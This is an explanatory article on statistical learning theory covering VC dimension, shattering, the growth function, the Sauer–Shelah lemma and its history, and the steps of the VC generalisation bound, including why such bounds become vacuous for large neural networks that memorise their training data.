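# VC-dimension bounds and classifiers that memorise their training data

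## What a generalisation bound says and when it says nothing

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the size of the largest collection of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the idea as part of statistical learning theory, a field that began in Russia in the 1960s and studies when success on known examples carries over to new ones.

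The VC dimension is mainly used in theorems that limit how far a classifier's error on new inputs can exceed its error on its training examples. The smaller the VC dimension is relative to the number of examples, the tighter the limit. For large neural networks the limit usually exceeds 100%, yet many of these networks predict well. As early as 1995, the statistician Leo Breiman asked, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" A network overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that its predictions on new ones suffer.

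### The learning setting

The usual setup, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain at length in *Statistical Learning Theory*, starts with a probability distribution $D$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The training sample $S$ consists of $m$ pairs drawn independently from $D$. The examples the classifier faces later also come from $D$, which does not change over time. $D$ is unknown, and the theory makes no assumption about its shape.

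The independence assumption is reasonable for a large collection of handwritten digits from many different people. It fails in drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds do not represent the rest.

Labels can be noisy, as when someone sorting email by hand marks a good message as spam by mistake. Classes can also overlap. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that predicts sex from height alone will be wrong about at least 40% of people of that height. Even the best possible classifier may therefore have an error well above zero.

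A learning algorithm takes the sample and returns a classifier from its hypothesis class $H$, the set of all classifiers it could return. The designer fixes $H$ before seeing the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, give the example of a shopper who scores mangoes from 0 to 1 for colour and softness and wants to predict which ones are good. Each mango is then a point in a square, and one possible $H$ contains every classifier that draws a straight line across the square and classes the mangoes on one side as good. For a neural network, $H$ contains every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns a classifier in $H$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

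Two error rates matter for a classifier $h$. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example, and its training error is the share of the sample that it mislabels:

$$L_D(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y],\qquad L_S(h)=\frac{\text{number of examples in } S \text{ with } h(x)\neq y}{m}.$$

We can compute a classifier's training error, but not its true error, which depends on the unknown distribution $D$. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, and a small gap doesn't mean the classifier is good. For example, if two classes are equally common, a classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong on about half the sample and half of all new examples, so its gap is close to zero.

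### Fixed classifiers and chosen ones

Suppose somebody wrote down $h$ before seeing the sample. Each example is then an independent trial that $h$ fails with probability $L_D(h)$, and the training error is the observed failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 theorem about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the observed rate can stray from the true one:

$$\Pr\big[\,|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

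Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the discrepancy, and the right-hand side caps the probability of drawing a sample that misleads by that much. Writing $\delta$ for this cap and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0136, so in at least 95% of draws the observed error lies within 1.4 percentage points of the true error. Making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller widens this only to 2.0 points, but halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many examples. The probability is over the draw of the sample, since $h$ is not random, and $\delta$ allows for samples that happen not to resemble $D$.

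A trained classifier's training error can understate its true error, because the algorithm picked the classifier for doing well on those examples. Suppose 1,024 classifiers each label emails by their own coin flips, so every one has a true error of about 50%. On a sample of ten emails, the chance that any particular classifier gets all ten right is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. When that happens, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns a classifier with zero training error.

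*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) identifies the faulty step. For each fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that misleading samples have total probability at most $\delta$. It doesn't specify which samples those are, and they can differ from one classifier to the next. So every sample could be misleading for the classifier that the algorithm builds from it.

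Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example of a classifier that memorises its training data. The input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. The algorithm stores its training examples in a table. It returns the stored label for any input in the table and +1 for anything else. The training error is zero and the true error is 50%, however large the sample. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the finished table on fresh samples, and on almost any of them the table will get about half the answers wrong. The inequality doesn't cover the training sample, because the table was built from it.

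One way to avoid the problem is to keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished classifier on them. The classifier counts as fixed with respect to these examples because training didn't use them, so 10,000 held-back images are enough to estimate its true error to within 1.4 percentage points. This is the better method for anyone who only wants to know the error. Its drawback, as Nagarajan points out, is that it doesn't explain how training found a classifier that does well on unseen data.

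The alternative is to prove a limit that covers every member of $H$ at once:

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^m}\big[\text{for every } h\in H:\; L_D(h)-L_S(h)\le\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The words "for every $h$" are now inside the brackets, so there is a single set of misleading samples for the whole class, with total probability at most $\delta$. On any other sample, the limit applies to whichever member the algorithm returns, however it chose. This property, in which training error is close to true error for all members of a class at once, is called uniform convergence. It requires a larger $\varepsilon$, which grows with the flexibility of $H$, and the VC dimension is a measure of that flexibility.

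### Vacuous and uninformative bounds

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the gap between true error and training error that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples. Adding the training error gives a limit on the true error. For example, a classifier with a training error of 3% and a gap of at most 10 percentage points has a true error of at most 13%. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) distinguishes limits on the gap from limits on the error itself, because a limit on the gap always gives a limit on the error, but the reverse can fail. When the training error is zero, the gap equals the true error.

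The value of $\varepsilon$ can be 1 or more. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, an upper limit of 100% or more holds trivially for every classifier, and such a bound is called vacuous. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) calls it "tautological". The limit on the error can be vacuous even when the limit on the gap is below 1. For example, a training error of 30% and a gap of at most 80 percentage points give a limit of 110%.

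A bound below 100% is also uninformative if it is no lower than the error from random guessing. That error is 50% with two equally common classes and 90% with ten, so the threshold depends on the task.

| Limit on the true error | Two equally common classes | Ten equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | informative | informative |
| 60% | uninformative | informative |
| 95% | uninformative | uninformative |
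| 130% | vacuous | vacuous |

A generalisation bound has to be lower to be informative when the classes are unequal. If 10% of emails are spam, a filter that lets everything through has an error of 10%, so a bound of 20% on a trained filter's error gives no reason to think that the trained filter is any better.

Papers differ on what makes a bound vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives an error above 100% as its example. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts a bound as non-vacuous only if it beats a random guess. It uses this stricter convention because it measures language models by log-loss, the number of bits of surprise at each next piece of text, which has no maximum corresponding to 100%. A uniform guess over the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, has a log-loss of 15.62 bits, so the paper classes a limit of 14.84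 bits as non-vacuous and one of 20.11 bits as vacuous. The lower limit beats the uniform guess by less than one bit, so a bound that an abstract calls non-vacuous may be only slightly better than guessing.

### Memorising and overparameterised

A memorising classifier, also called an interpolating classifier, fits every label in its training sample, including any wrong or random ones. An overparameterised model has more adjustable weights than training examples. Memorisation and overparameterisation often occur together in deep learning, but either can occur without the other.

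The stored table and the nearest-neighbour rule both memorise their training data, and neither has weights to train. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest stored example. On the task with the boundary at 0.5, it misclassifies only inputs close to the boundary, on average about $1/(2m)$ of all inputs. With 1,000 examples that is 0.05%, against 50% for the table. Both have a training error of zero on the same data, but they differ in how they treat inputs they have not stored.

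When labels are noisy, the nearest-neighbour rule can have a higher error than the best classifier, however much training data it has. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider labels that are +1 with probability 90% at every input, so the best classifier always predicts +1 and has an error of 10%. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong whenever the new label differs from the label of the nearest training point, which happens with probability $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$.

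A network can have far more weights than training examples and still not memorise them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 1.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the network fitted all the correct labels, but training failed to converge on random ones. Practitioners also commonly stop training before the network has fitted every example. Belkin stresses that good prediction does not require memorising and that in some models it is provably better to avoid it.

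A classifier that memorises its training data can still predict well on new data, although statisticians long took memorising as a warning. Belkin cites a standard textbook's statement that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) finds that, in the models it analyses, the warning holds for the smallest model able to fit the training data exactly, where the error on new data rises sharply. Beyond that size, adding weights leaves the training error at zero and can reduce the error on new data.

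### The puzzle

Zhang and colleagues found that the same network, trained by the same procedure, can fit either the correct labels of a set of images or random labels with zero training error. It classifies most new images correctly after training on the correct labels, but does no better than chance after training on random ones. A bound that depends only on the training error, the hypothesis class and the number of examples must give the same limit in both cases, since all three are the same. Because that limit must hold for the random labels, it cannot be small for the correct ones. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) begins its list of questions that classical theory has trouble answering with why such powerful networks do not overfit.

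None of this refutes the theory. If a network's true error is 14% and the theorem limits it to 130%, the theorem is correct but uninformative, because error can't exceed 100%. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a guarantee covering every possible distribution requires a class of limited flexibility, but a classifier from a more flexible class can still do well on the particular distribution it meets, so the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the random-label result in the same way, as showing that bounds computed from a network's architecture alone are usually too weak.

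People disagree about how much new theory the puzzle calls for. Zhang and colleagues titled their paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Wilson (2025) replies in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He shows that a polynomial of degree 150, with a larger penalty on higher-power terms, also fits both structured data and pure noise, so this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. He agrees that the VC dimension does not explain it, but argues that other bounds do, some of them also decades old, because they take into account which classifiers a method prefers as well as which ones it could return.

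## Shattering, the growth function and VC dimension

If $H$ had a thousand members, one could prove uniform convergence by adding up each member's chance of a misleading sample. Infinitely many straight lines cross the mango square, so the sum is useless for that class. But many of those lines label any given sample identically. A straight line can sort ten mangoes into good and bad in at most 92 different ways, so on those ten the infinite class amounts to at most 92 classifiers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, built their theory on this count of labellings.

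### Definitions

Suppose every classifier gives one of two labels, + or −. Take a set $C$ of $m$ different inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and list the labels that a classifier $h$ gives them. That list is a labelling of $C$. The labellings that the whole class can produce are

$$H_C=\{(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_m)) : h\in H\}.$$

There are $2^m$ conceivable labellings of $m$ points. The class shatters $C$ if it produces all of them, that is, if $|H_C|=2^m$.

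The growth function is the largest number of labellings the class can give to any $m$ points:

$$\Pi(m)=\max_{|C|=m}|H_C|.$$

The VC dimension $d$ is the largest $m$ for which $\Pi(m)=2^m$. If the equality holds for every $m$, the VC dimension is infinite.

The growth function takes a maximum over sets of points, so a VC dimension of $d$ means that classifiers in $H$ can produce every labelling of *some* set of $d$ points. This doesn't imply that $H$ shatters every set of $d$ points, and usually it doesn't, as the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* warns. The points are chosen first, then the labels, then the classifier, so the same points must work for every labelling.

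Proving that the VC dimension is exactly $d$ therefore takes two arguments. Finding one set of $d$ points that $H$ shatters shows that the dimension is at least $d$. Showing that it is at most $d$ requires finding, for *every* set of $d+1$ points, a labelling that no member of $H$ produces. Larger sets need no separate check because, as Sali and Yan (2026) note in *More Shattering News*, a class that shatters a set also shatters each of its subsets. A shattered set of $d+5$ points, for example, would contain a shattered set of $d+1$.

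### Thresholds, intervals and rectangles

A threshold classifier on a line gives + to every number below some cut-off $a$ and − to the rest. Given $m$ different numbers, the cut-off determines only how many of them, counting from the left, get a +. This count runs from 0 to $m$, so $\Pi(m)=m+1$. One point can get either label, but no cut-off gives − to the smaller of two points and + to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1.

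An interval classifier labels numbers between two end points + and all others −. Among $m$ distinct points, those labelled + form an unbroken run, so intervals can produce $m(m+1)/2$ labellings with at least one + and one with none. They can produce all four labellings of two points but not the labelling +, −, + of three, so the VC dimension is $d=2$. For ten points, they can produce 56 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

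The class of rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides has VC dimension $d=4$. It shatters four points in a diamond pattern, because a rectangle can contain any subset of them and leave out the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* that it shatters no set of five points. They label a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point + and a remaining point −. Any rectangle that contains the + points also contains the − point, so no rectangle produces this labelling. The class can't shatter the four corners of an upright square either, since a rectangle containing two opposite corners also contains the other two, but its VC dimension is still 4 because one shattered set of four points is enough.

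### Straight lines in the plane

A classifier here is a straight line and a choice of which side gets +. Three points that don't lie on one line can get all eight labellings. A line can separate any one point from the other two or leave all three on the same side, and swapping the sides gives the remaining labellings. Three points on one line can get only six, because no classifier can give the middle point a different label from the outer two. One set of three points that gets all eight labellings is enough to show that $d$ is at least 3.

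Four points in general position (no three on a line) can be arranged in two ways. If they form the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all of them. In both arrangements, lines can't produce that labelling or its reverse, which leaves 14 of the 16. Four points with three or more on a line allow even fewer labellings, so no four points can be shattered and $d=3$.

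Adding one point at a time gives the count for larger sets. Suppose lines can label $m$ points in $L(m)$ ways, and a new point $p$ is added. Each old labelling can be extended with at least one label for $p$. Both labels are possible exactly when some line through $p$ produces the old labelling, because a slight shift then puts $p$ on either side. Rotating a line through $p$ by a full turn counts these cases. The line crosses each of the $m$ old points twice, and the labelling changes each time, which gives $2m$ labellings. Hence $L(m+1)=L(m)+2m$. Starting from $L(1)=2$, the sequence runs 2, 4, 8, 14, 22 and reaches 92 at ten points, or 9% of the 1,024 possible labellings.

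The same argument works in more dimensions, with flat surfaces (hyperplanes) instead of lines. For $m$ points in general position in $n$-dimensional space, the number of labellings is

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{i},$$

where $\binom{m-1}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ things out of $m-1$. *Linear separability* (2015) states this result, which Thomas Cover published in 1965, as a fraction of all $2^m$ labellings. The geometry is much older: Cover and Efron trace the two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826.

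Hyperplanes in $n$ dimensions have VC dimension $n+1$. For the lower bound, consider the origin and the $n$ points one unit along each axis, with any labels $y_0,y_1,\dots,y_n$, each +1 or −1. The hyperplane with weight $y_i$ on coordinate $i$ and constant $y_0/2$ gives a score of $y_0/2$ at the origin and $y_i+y_0/2$ at the $i$-th axis point. These scores have the same signs as $y_0$ and $y_i$, so every point gets its label. For the upper bound, Radon's theorem guarantees that any $n+2$ points split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex sets containing them) overlap. No hyperplane can put those two groups on opposite sides, so no set of $n+2$ points can be shattered.

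### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

For rectangles or lines one can count labellings by hand, but for most classes one can't. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a limit that needs nothing except the VC dimension. If $H$ has VC dimension $d$, then for every $m$

$$\Pi(m)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i},\qquad\text{and for } m\ge d\ge 1,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}\le\left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{d},$$

with $e\approx2.718$. The simpler form on the right takes three steps. Since $m/d$ is at least 1, multiplying the $i$-th term by $(m/d)^{d-i}$ can only increase it. Extending the sum from $d$ to $m$ can only add to it. The binomial theorem then turns the total into $(m/d)^d(1+d/m)^m$, and $(1+d/m)^m$ is at most $e^d$.

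For straight lines in the plane, with $d=3$, the two limits compare with the exact count like this:

| Points $m$ | All labellings, $2^m$ | Lines, exact count | Sauer–Shelah sum | $(em/3)^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 176 | 744 |
| 100 | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 9,902 | 166,751 | about 744,000 |

The simpler form is looser than the trivial limit $2^m$ until there are ten points. By a hundred points, the choice of column hardly matters because all three counts are negligible next to $10^{30}$.

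### Proof by counting shattered sets

The shortest proof uses a stronger result. Given $m$ points, each labelling corresponds to the set of points it marks +, so a class becomes a finite family $\mathcal F$ of subsets of the $m$ points. The family shatters a set $S$ of these points if every subset of $S$, including the empty set, is the intersection of $S$ with some member of $\mathcal F$. Alain Pajor proved in 1985 that **a finite family shatters at least as many sets as it has members**.

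The proof is by induction on the size of the family. A family with one member shatters the empty set, so it shatters at least one set.

Now suppose $\mathcal F$ has two or more members and the statement holds for all smaller families. Some point $x$ belongs to one member of $\mathcal F$ but not to another. Split $\mathcal F$ into $\mathcal F_1$, the members that contain $x$, and $\mathcal F_0$, the members that don't. Both are non-empty and smaller than $\mathcal F$, so $\mathcal F_1$ shatters at least $|\mathcal F_1|$ sets and $\mathcal F_0$ at least $|\mathcal F_0|$. None of these sets contains $x$, because a family can shatter a set containing $x$ only if some of its members contain $x$ and others don't.

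Let $S$ be one of these sets. If only one of the two subfamilies shatters $S$, it counts once in the total, and $\mathcal F$ shatters it too. If both do, $S$ counts twice, and $\mathcal F$ shatters both $S$ and $S\cup\{x\}$, because members of $\mathcal F_1$ pick out the subsets of $S\cup\{x\}$ that contain $x$ and members of $\mathcal F_0$ pick out the rest. So $\mathcal F$ shatters at least $|\mathcal F_1|+|\mathcal F_0|=|\mathcal F|$ sets.

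The lemma follows from Pajor's statement. There are $m$ points to which $H$ gives $\Pi(m)$ labellings, so $H$ shatters at least $\Pi(m)$ subsets of them. Each shattered subset has at most $d$ points, and $m$ points have $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$ subsets of size at most $d$, so $\Pi(m)$ is at most this sum.

The proof also explains the gap between 15 and 14 in the table. Given four points in general position, lines shatter every subset except the full set, which makes 15 shattered subsets for 14 labellings. Sali and Yan recount that under a stricter notion, order shattering, the number of order-shattered sets always equals the number of members of the family. The gap therefore comes entirely from sets that are shattered but not order-shattered.

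Thresholds, with $m+1$ labellings, and intervals both attain the lemma's bound exactly. For any $d$, so does the class of lookup tables that give − to at most $d$ listed inputs and + to all others, since its labellings of $m$ points are precisely those with $d$ or fewer minuses. So no smaller bound that depends only on $m$ and $d$ can hold for every class, though a particular class, such as the straight lines, may have fewer labellings.

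*VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) gives a different proof, which counts the labellings missing from a family of VC dimension at most $d$. It writes each labelling as a string of $m$ zeros and ones and considers polynomials of degree at most $m-d-1$ in those $m$ variables. Any such polynomial that is non-zero on some string is also non-zero on some missing labelling. Two polynomials that differ on some string must therefore differ on a missing labelling, so the number of missing labellings is at least the dimension of the space of polynomials, $\sum_{i=0}^{m-d-1}\binom{m}{i}$. Subtracting this from $2^m$ gives the Sauer–Shelah bound on the size of the family.

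### From doubling to polynomial growth

Up to $m=d$, each extra point doubles the maximum number of labellings. Beyond that, the number grows no faster than a fixed power of $m$. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that every growth function either equals $2^m$ for all $m$ or is at most $m^k+1$ for some fixed $k$, so no class has a growth function of about $2^{\sqrt m}$.

The change is so sharp because one missing pattern on a small set rules out many labellings of every larger set containing those points. Ten points in the plane contain 210 groups of four, and each group lacks two patterns. Each missing pattern rules out $2^6=64$ of the 1,024 labellings of the ten points. These exclusions overlap heavily, but together they leave only 92 labellings.

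The bound on the generalisation gap depends on the logarithm of the growth function divided by the number of examples. This ratio shrinks towards zero as the sample grows if the VC dimension $d$ is finite, but stays at $\ln 2\approx0.69$ at every sample size if $d$ is infinite.

### Who found the lemma

The usual name omits Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who published the result first. According to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013), they stated it without proof in a 1968 paper limited to three pages. Their proof appeared in 1971, with a sum that runs one term further than the modern one. For lines and ten points, their bound gives fewer than 386 labellings, while the modern bound gives at most 176. Norbert Sauer proved the best possible bound in 1972, after Paul Erdős had passed the question on to him. Saharon Shelah published his version the same year, for use in mathematical logic, and credited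 Micha Perles.

Sauer told Bottou he had heard that Shelah asked Perles to prove such a lemma, Perles did, both forgot about it, and Shelah asked him again. Bottou suspects that Erdős got the question from the 1968 announcement, or from Richard Dudley's review of it, but says this can't be established with certainty. In a note on his website, *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, Bottou adds that the difference between the 1971 and 1972 limits has little effect on learning theory.

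### Parameters

In the examples so far, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters: one for a threshold, two for an interval, four for a rectangle and three for a line (two weights and a constant). This need not hold for other classes, or even for the same class written differently. If we write a threshold as the sum of a thousand parameters, we create no new classifiers, so the VC dimension is still 1.

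In the other direction, a single parameter can give an infinite VC dimension. Let the classifier with parameter $\omega$ give + to a number $x$ when $\sin(\omega x)>0$ and − otherwise. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave the proof that this class shatters arbitrarily large sets as an exercise. One solution uses the points $0.1,\ 0.01,\ 0.001$ and so on, with $x_i=10^{-i}$. Set $b_i=1$ if point $i$ should get − and $b_i=0$ if it should get +, and choose

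$$\omega=\pi\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}b_i\,10^{i}\Big).$$

Suppose we want to label three points −, +, −. Then $\omega=\pi(1+10+1000)=1011\pi$, and the angles $\omega x$ are $101.1\pi$, $10.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$. Sine repeats every $2\pi$, so these are equivalent to $1.1\pi$, $0.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$, where the sine is negative, positive and negative. In general, the digits of $\omega/\pi$ for later points contribute whole multiples of $2\pi$, and the digits for earlier points contribute less than $\pi/9$ in total, so the point's own digit determines the sign.

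The parameter $\omega$ stores the labels, using one decimal digit for each. This is possible only because a real number has unlimited digits. If a computer holds $\omega$ in 32 bits, the class has at most $2^{32}$ classifiers, so its VC dimension is at most 32. Unlike the sine class, the usual kinds of neural network have a finite VC dimension, though it can exceed the number of weights.

### Number of classifiers

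The figure of 32 comes from the bound $d\le\log_2|H|$, which holds for any finite class $H$ of VC dimension $d$ because shattering $d$ points requires at least $2^d$ different members, one for each labelling. The VC dimension can be far below this bound. A class of a million different thresholds has $d=1$, although its size alone would allow 19, and the infinite class of all thresholds also has $d=1$.

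### Fitting one labelling

A class shatters $m$ points if it can produce all $2^m$ labellings of them, whereas fitting a training set requires only one labelling. A class with a single classifier has VC dimension 0, yet that classifier may happen to match a million training labels.

A class can fit random labels on a sample larger than its VC dimension. A linear classifier with 1,000 weights and no constant term has VC dimension $d=1000$. The lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give an approximation for the share of labellings that such a classifier can produce. For 1,800 points in general position the share is above 99.999%, so the classifier can almost certainly fit random labels on a sample 1.8 times its VC dimension. At 2,000 points the share is one half, and at 2,200 it is about 1 in 100,000.

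Fitting random labels does give a lower limit on $d$, however. If a class can produce at least half of all labellings of $m$ points, the Sauer–Shelah sum must be at least $2^{m-1}$. Because binomial coefficients are symmetric, this requires $d\ge(m-1)/2$. For 50,000 points with binary labels, $d$ would have to be at least 25,000. One successful fit to random labels is strong evidence that the class can produce at least half of the labellings, but not a proof, because a class that could produce only 1% of them could still fit a random one, though only 1% of the time.

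### The class of all lookup tables

One class of classifiers consists of all finite memorising tables, like the one in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example, over an infinite set of possible inputs. For any $m$ inputs with any labels, this class contains the table that lists exactly those inputs with those labels.

This is more than an infinite VC dimension requires. The sine class has an infinite VC dimension but cannot shatter the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, because no $\omega$ produces the labels +, +, −, +. The first three labels force $\omega$, up to multiples of $2\pi$, to lie between $\pi/3$ and $\pi/2$, where $\sin(4\omega)$ is negative. The class of lookup tables, by contrast, shatters every finite set of inputs, so $\Pi(m)=2^m$ for every $m$, even though some of the tables in the class predict well.

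## The VC bound step by step, and the theorems it rests on

The growth function counts labellings of finitely many points, but true error depends on every input the distribution $D$ can produce. Vapnik and Chervonenkis connected the two by comparing the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. The rest of their proof uses standard results from probability, each of which loosens the bound somewhat.

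### Hoeffding's inequality for one classifier

For a classifier fixed before the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 0.014 when $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Mistakes count as 0 or 1, but the inequality also holds for independent quantities that lie anywhere between two numbers $a$ and $b$. Lecture notes from UMass (2017) give the general form. If $\bar Z$ is the average of $m$ such quantities and $\mu$ is its expected value, then

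$$\Pr\big[\,|\bar Z-\mu|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

For mistakes, $b-a=1$. A wider range weakens the limit. For quantities between −1 and 1, which appear later in the proof, the exponent is a quarter as large.

### The union bound for a finite class

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. For each classifier $h$ in a finite class, take the event that the sample misleads about $h$ by $\varepsilon$ or more. Hoeffding's inequality limits each event's probability to $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, so

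$$\Pr\big[\text{some } h\in H \text{ has } |L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\ge\varepsilon\big]\le 2|H|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2},\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 1,000 classifiers and the same $m$ and $\delta$ as before, the gap is at most 0.023 for all of them at once. With a million classifiers it is at most 0.030. The bound grows slowly with the size of the class because it depends on the size only through a logarithm.

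The coin-flipping classifiers from the email example show that the formula allows for lucky fits. With 1,024 classifiers and ten emails, it limits the gap to 0.73. A classifier that gets all ten emails right by luck has a gap of 0.5, which is within that limit.

The union bound doesn't require the events to be independent, so it applies even though every classifier is judged on the same sample. But it can be loose when events overlap. Two nearly identical lines have misleading training errors on almost the same samples, yet the bound adds both probabilities in full.

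According to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy* (2025), Bagnall and Stewart wrote a computer-checked proof of the finite-class result in the proof assistant Rocq in 2019 and used the result to certify the performance of small neural networks.

Rounding can also make an infinite class finite. A computer that stores a line's three numbers in 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{96}$ lines, so the formula gives a gap of at most 0.059 for $m=10{,}000$. The UMass notes describe this approach as unsatisfying because the result depends on the implementation. Storing the numbers in 64 bits raises the bound to 0.083, although the lines are practically the same.

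### Symmetrisation

Keeping one classifier for each labelling of the sample does not justify replacing $|H|$ in the finite-class formula with $\Pi(m)$, the number of labellings the class can give to the sample. Classifiers that agree on the sample can have very different true errors, as the memorising table and the correct rule do. The choice of which classifiers to keep would also depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality would not apply to them.

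Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided both problems by removing the true error from the calculation. Imagine a second sample $S'$ of $m$ examples, drawn from $D$ independently of $S$. Nobody collects it, and textbooks call it a ghost sample. If $m\varepsilon^2\ge2$, then

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{h\in H}|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|>\varepsilon\Big]\le 2\,\Pr\Big[\sup_{h\in H}|L_{S'}(h)-L_S(h)|\ge\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big],$$

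where "sup" stands for the largest value over the class. This step is called symmetrisation, because the two samples on the right play the same role.

To prove it, suppose the training sample is misleading, meaning some classifier $h_S$ has a gap larger than $\varepsilon$. The choice of $h_S$ does not depend on the ghost sample, so $h_S$ behaves there like a classifier fixed in advance. If its true error is $p$, its error rate on the ghost sample has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/m$, which is at most $1/(4m)$.

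Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of a random quantity lying a distance $t$ or more from its mean is at most its variance divided by $t^2$. For the ghost error of $h_S$ with $t=\varepsilon/2$, this chance is at most $1/(m\varepsilon^2)$, which is at most one half. So the ghost error is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true error with probability at least one half. When the training sample is misleading, the ghost error and the training error therefore differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at least one half, and rearranging gives the inequality.

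The factor of 2 is larger than necessary. With $m=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.16$, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the chance of an unhelpful ghost sample is at most 1 in 256, so a factor of 1.004 would do. The improvement would be tiny, because the factor ends up inside a logarithm. The condition $m\varepsilon^2\ge2$ doesn't restrict the result. As MLweb's *My first VC bound* points out, when the condition fails, the final bound on the probability exceeds 1 and is true anyway.

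### Counting labellings of both samples

The right-hand side involves only the $2m$ examples in the two samples. Their correct labels are given, so the labels a classifier assigns to the $2m$ inputs determine both of its error rates. Classifiers that label these inputs identically can therefore be counted as one, and there are at most $\Pi(2m)$ different labellings. For this reason, lecture slides from CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, describe the growth function as the "effective size" of the class.

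For straight lines, the counting formula simplifies to $m^2-m+2$ labellings of $m$ points. With 10,000 training examples, the two samples contain 20,000 points, which lines can label in at most 399,980,002 ways.

The set of possible labellings still depends on which $2m$ points are drawn, so the union bound can't be applied directly. The proof therefore holds the $2m$ examples fixed and introduces a different source of randomness.

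### Random swaps between the samples

We pair the first training example with the first ghost example, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, we toss a fair coin and swap the two examples if it lands heads. All $2m$ examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swaps don't change the probability of any outcome. We can therefore fix the $2m$ examples and calculate probabilities over the coin tosses alone.

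Take one labelling of the $2m$ inputs. For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be 1 if the labelling is wrong only on the ghost example, −1 if it is wrong only on the training example, and 0 if it is wrong on both or neither. Let $\sigma_i$ be −1 if the coin swaps the pair and 1 if it doesn't. After the swaps, the difference between the ghost error and the training error is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\Delta_i.$$

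Each term lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero. By the general form of Hoeffding's inequality, with $b-a=2$ and $t=\varepsilon/2$, the probability that the absolute value of this average is at least $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$. The labellings are now fixed, so by the union bound the probability that any of them shows such a difference is at most $2\Pi(2m)e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$. This bound is the same for every set of $2m$ examples, so it also holds on average over them.

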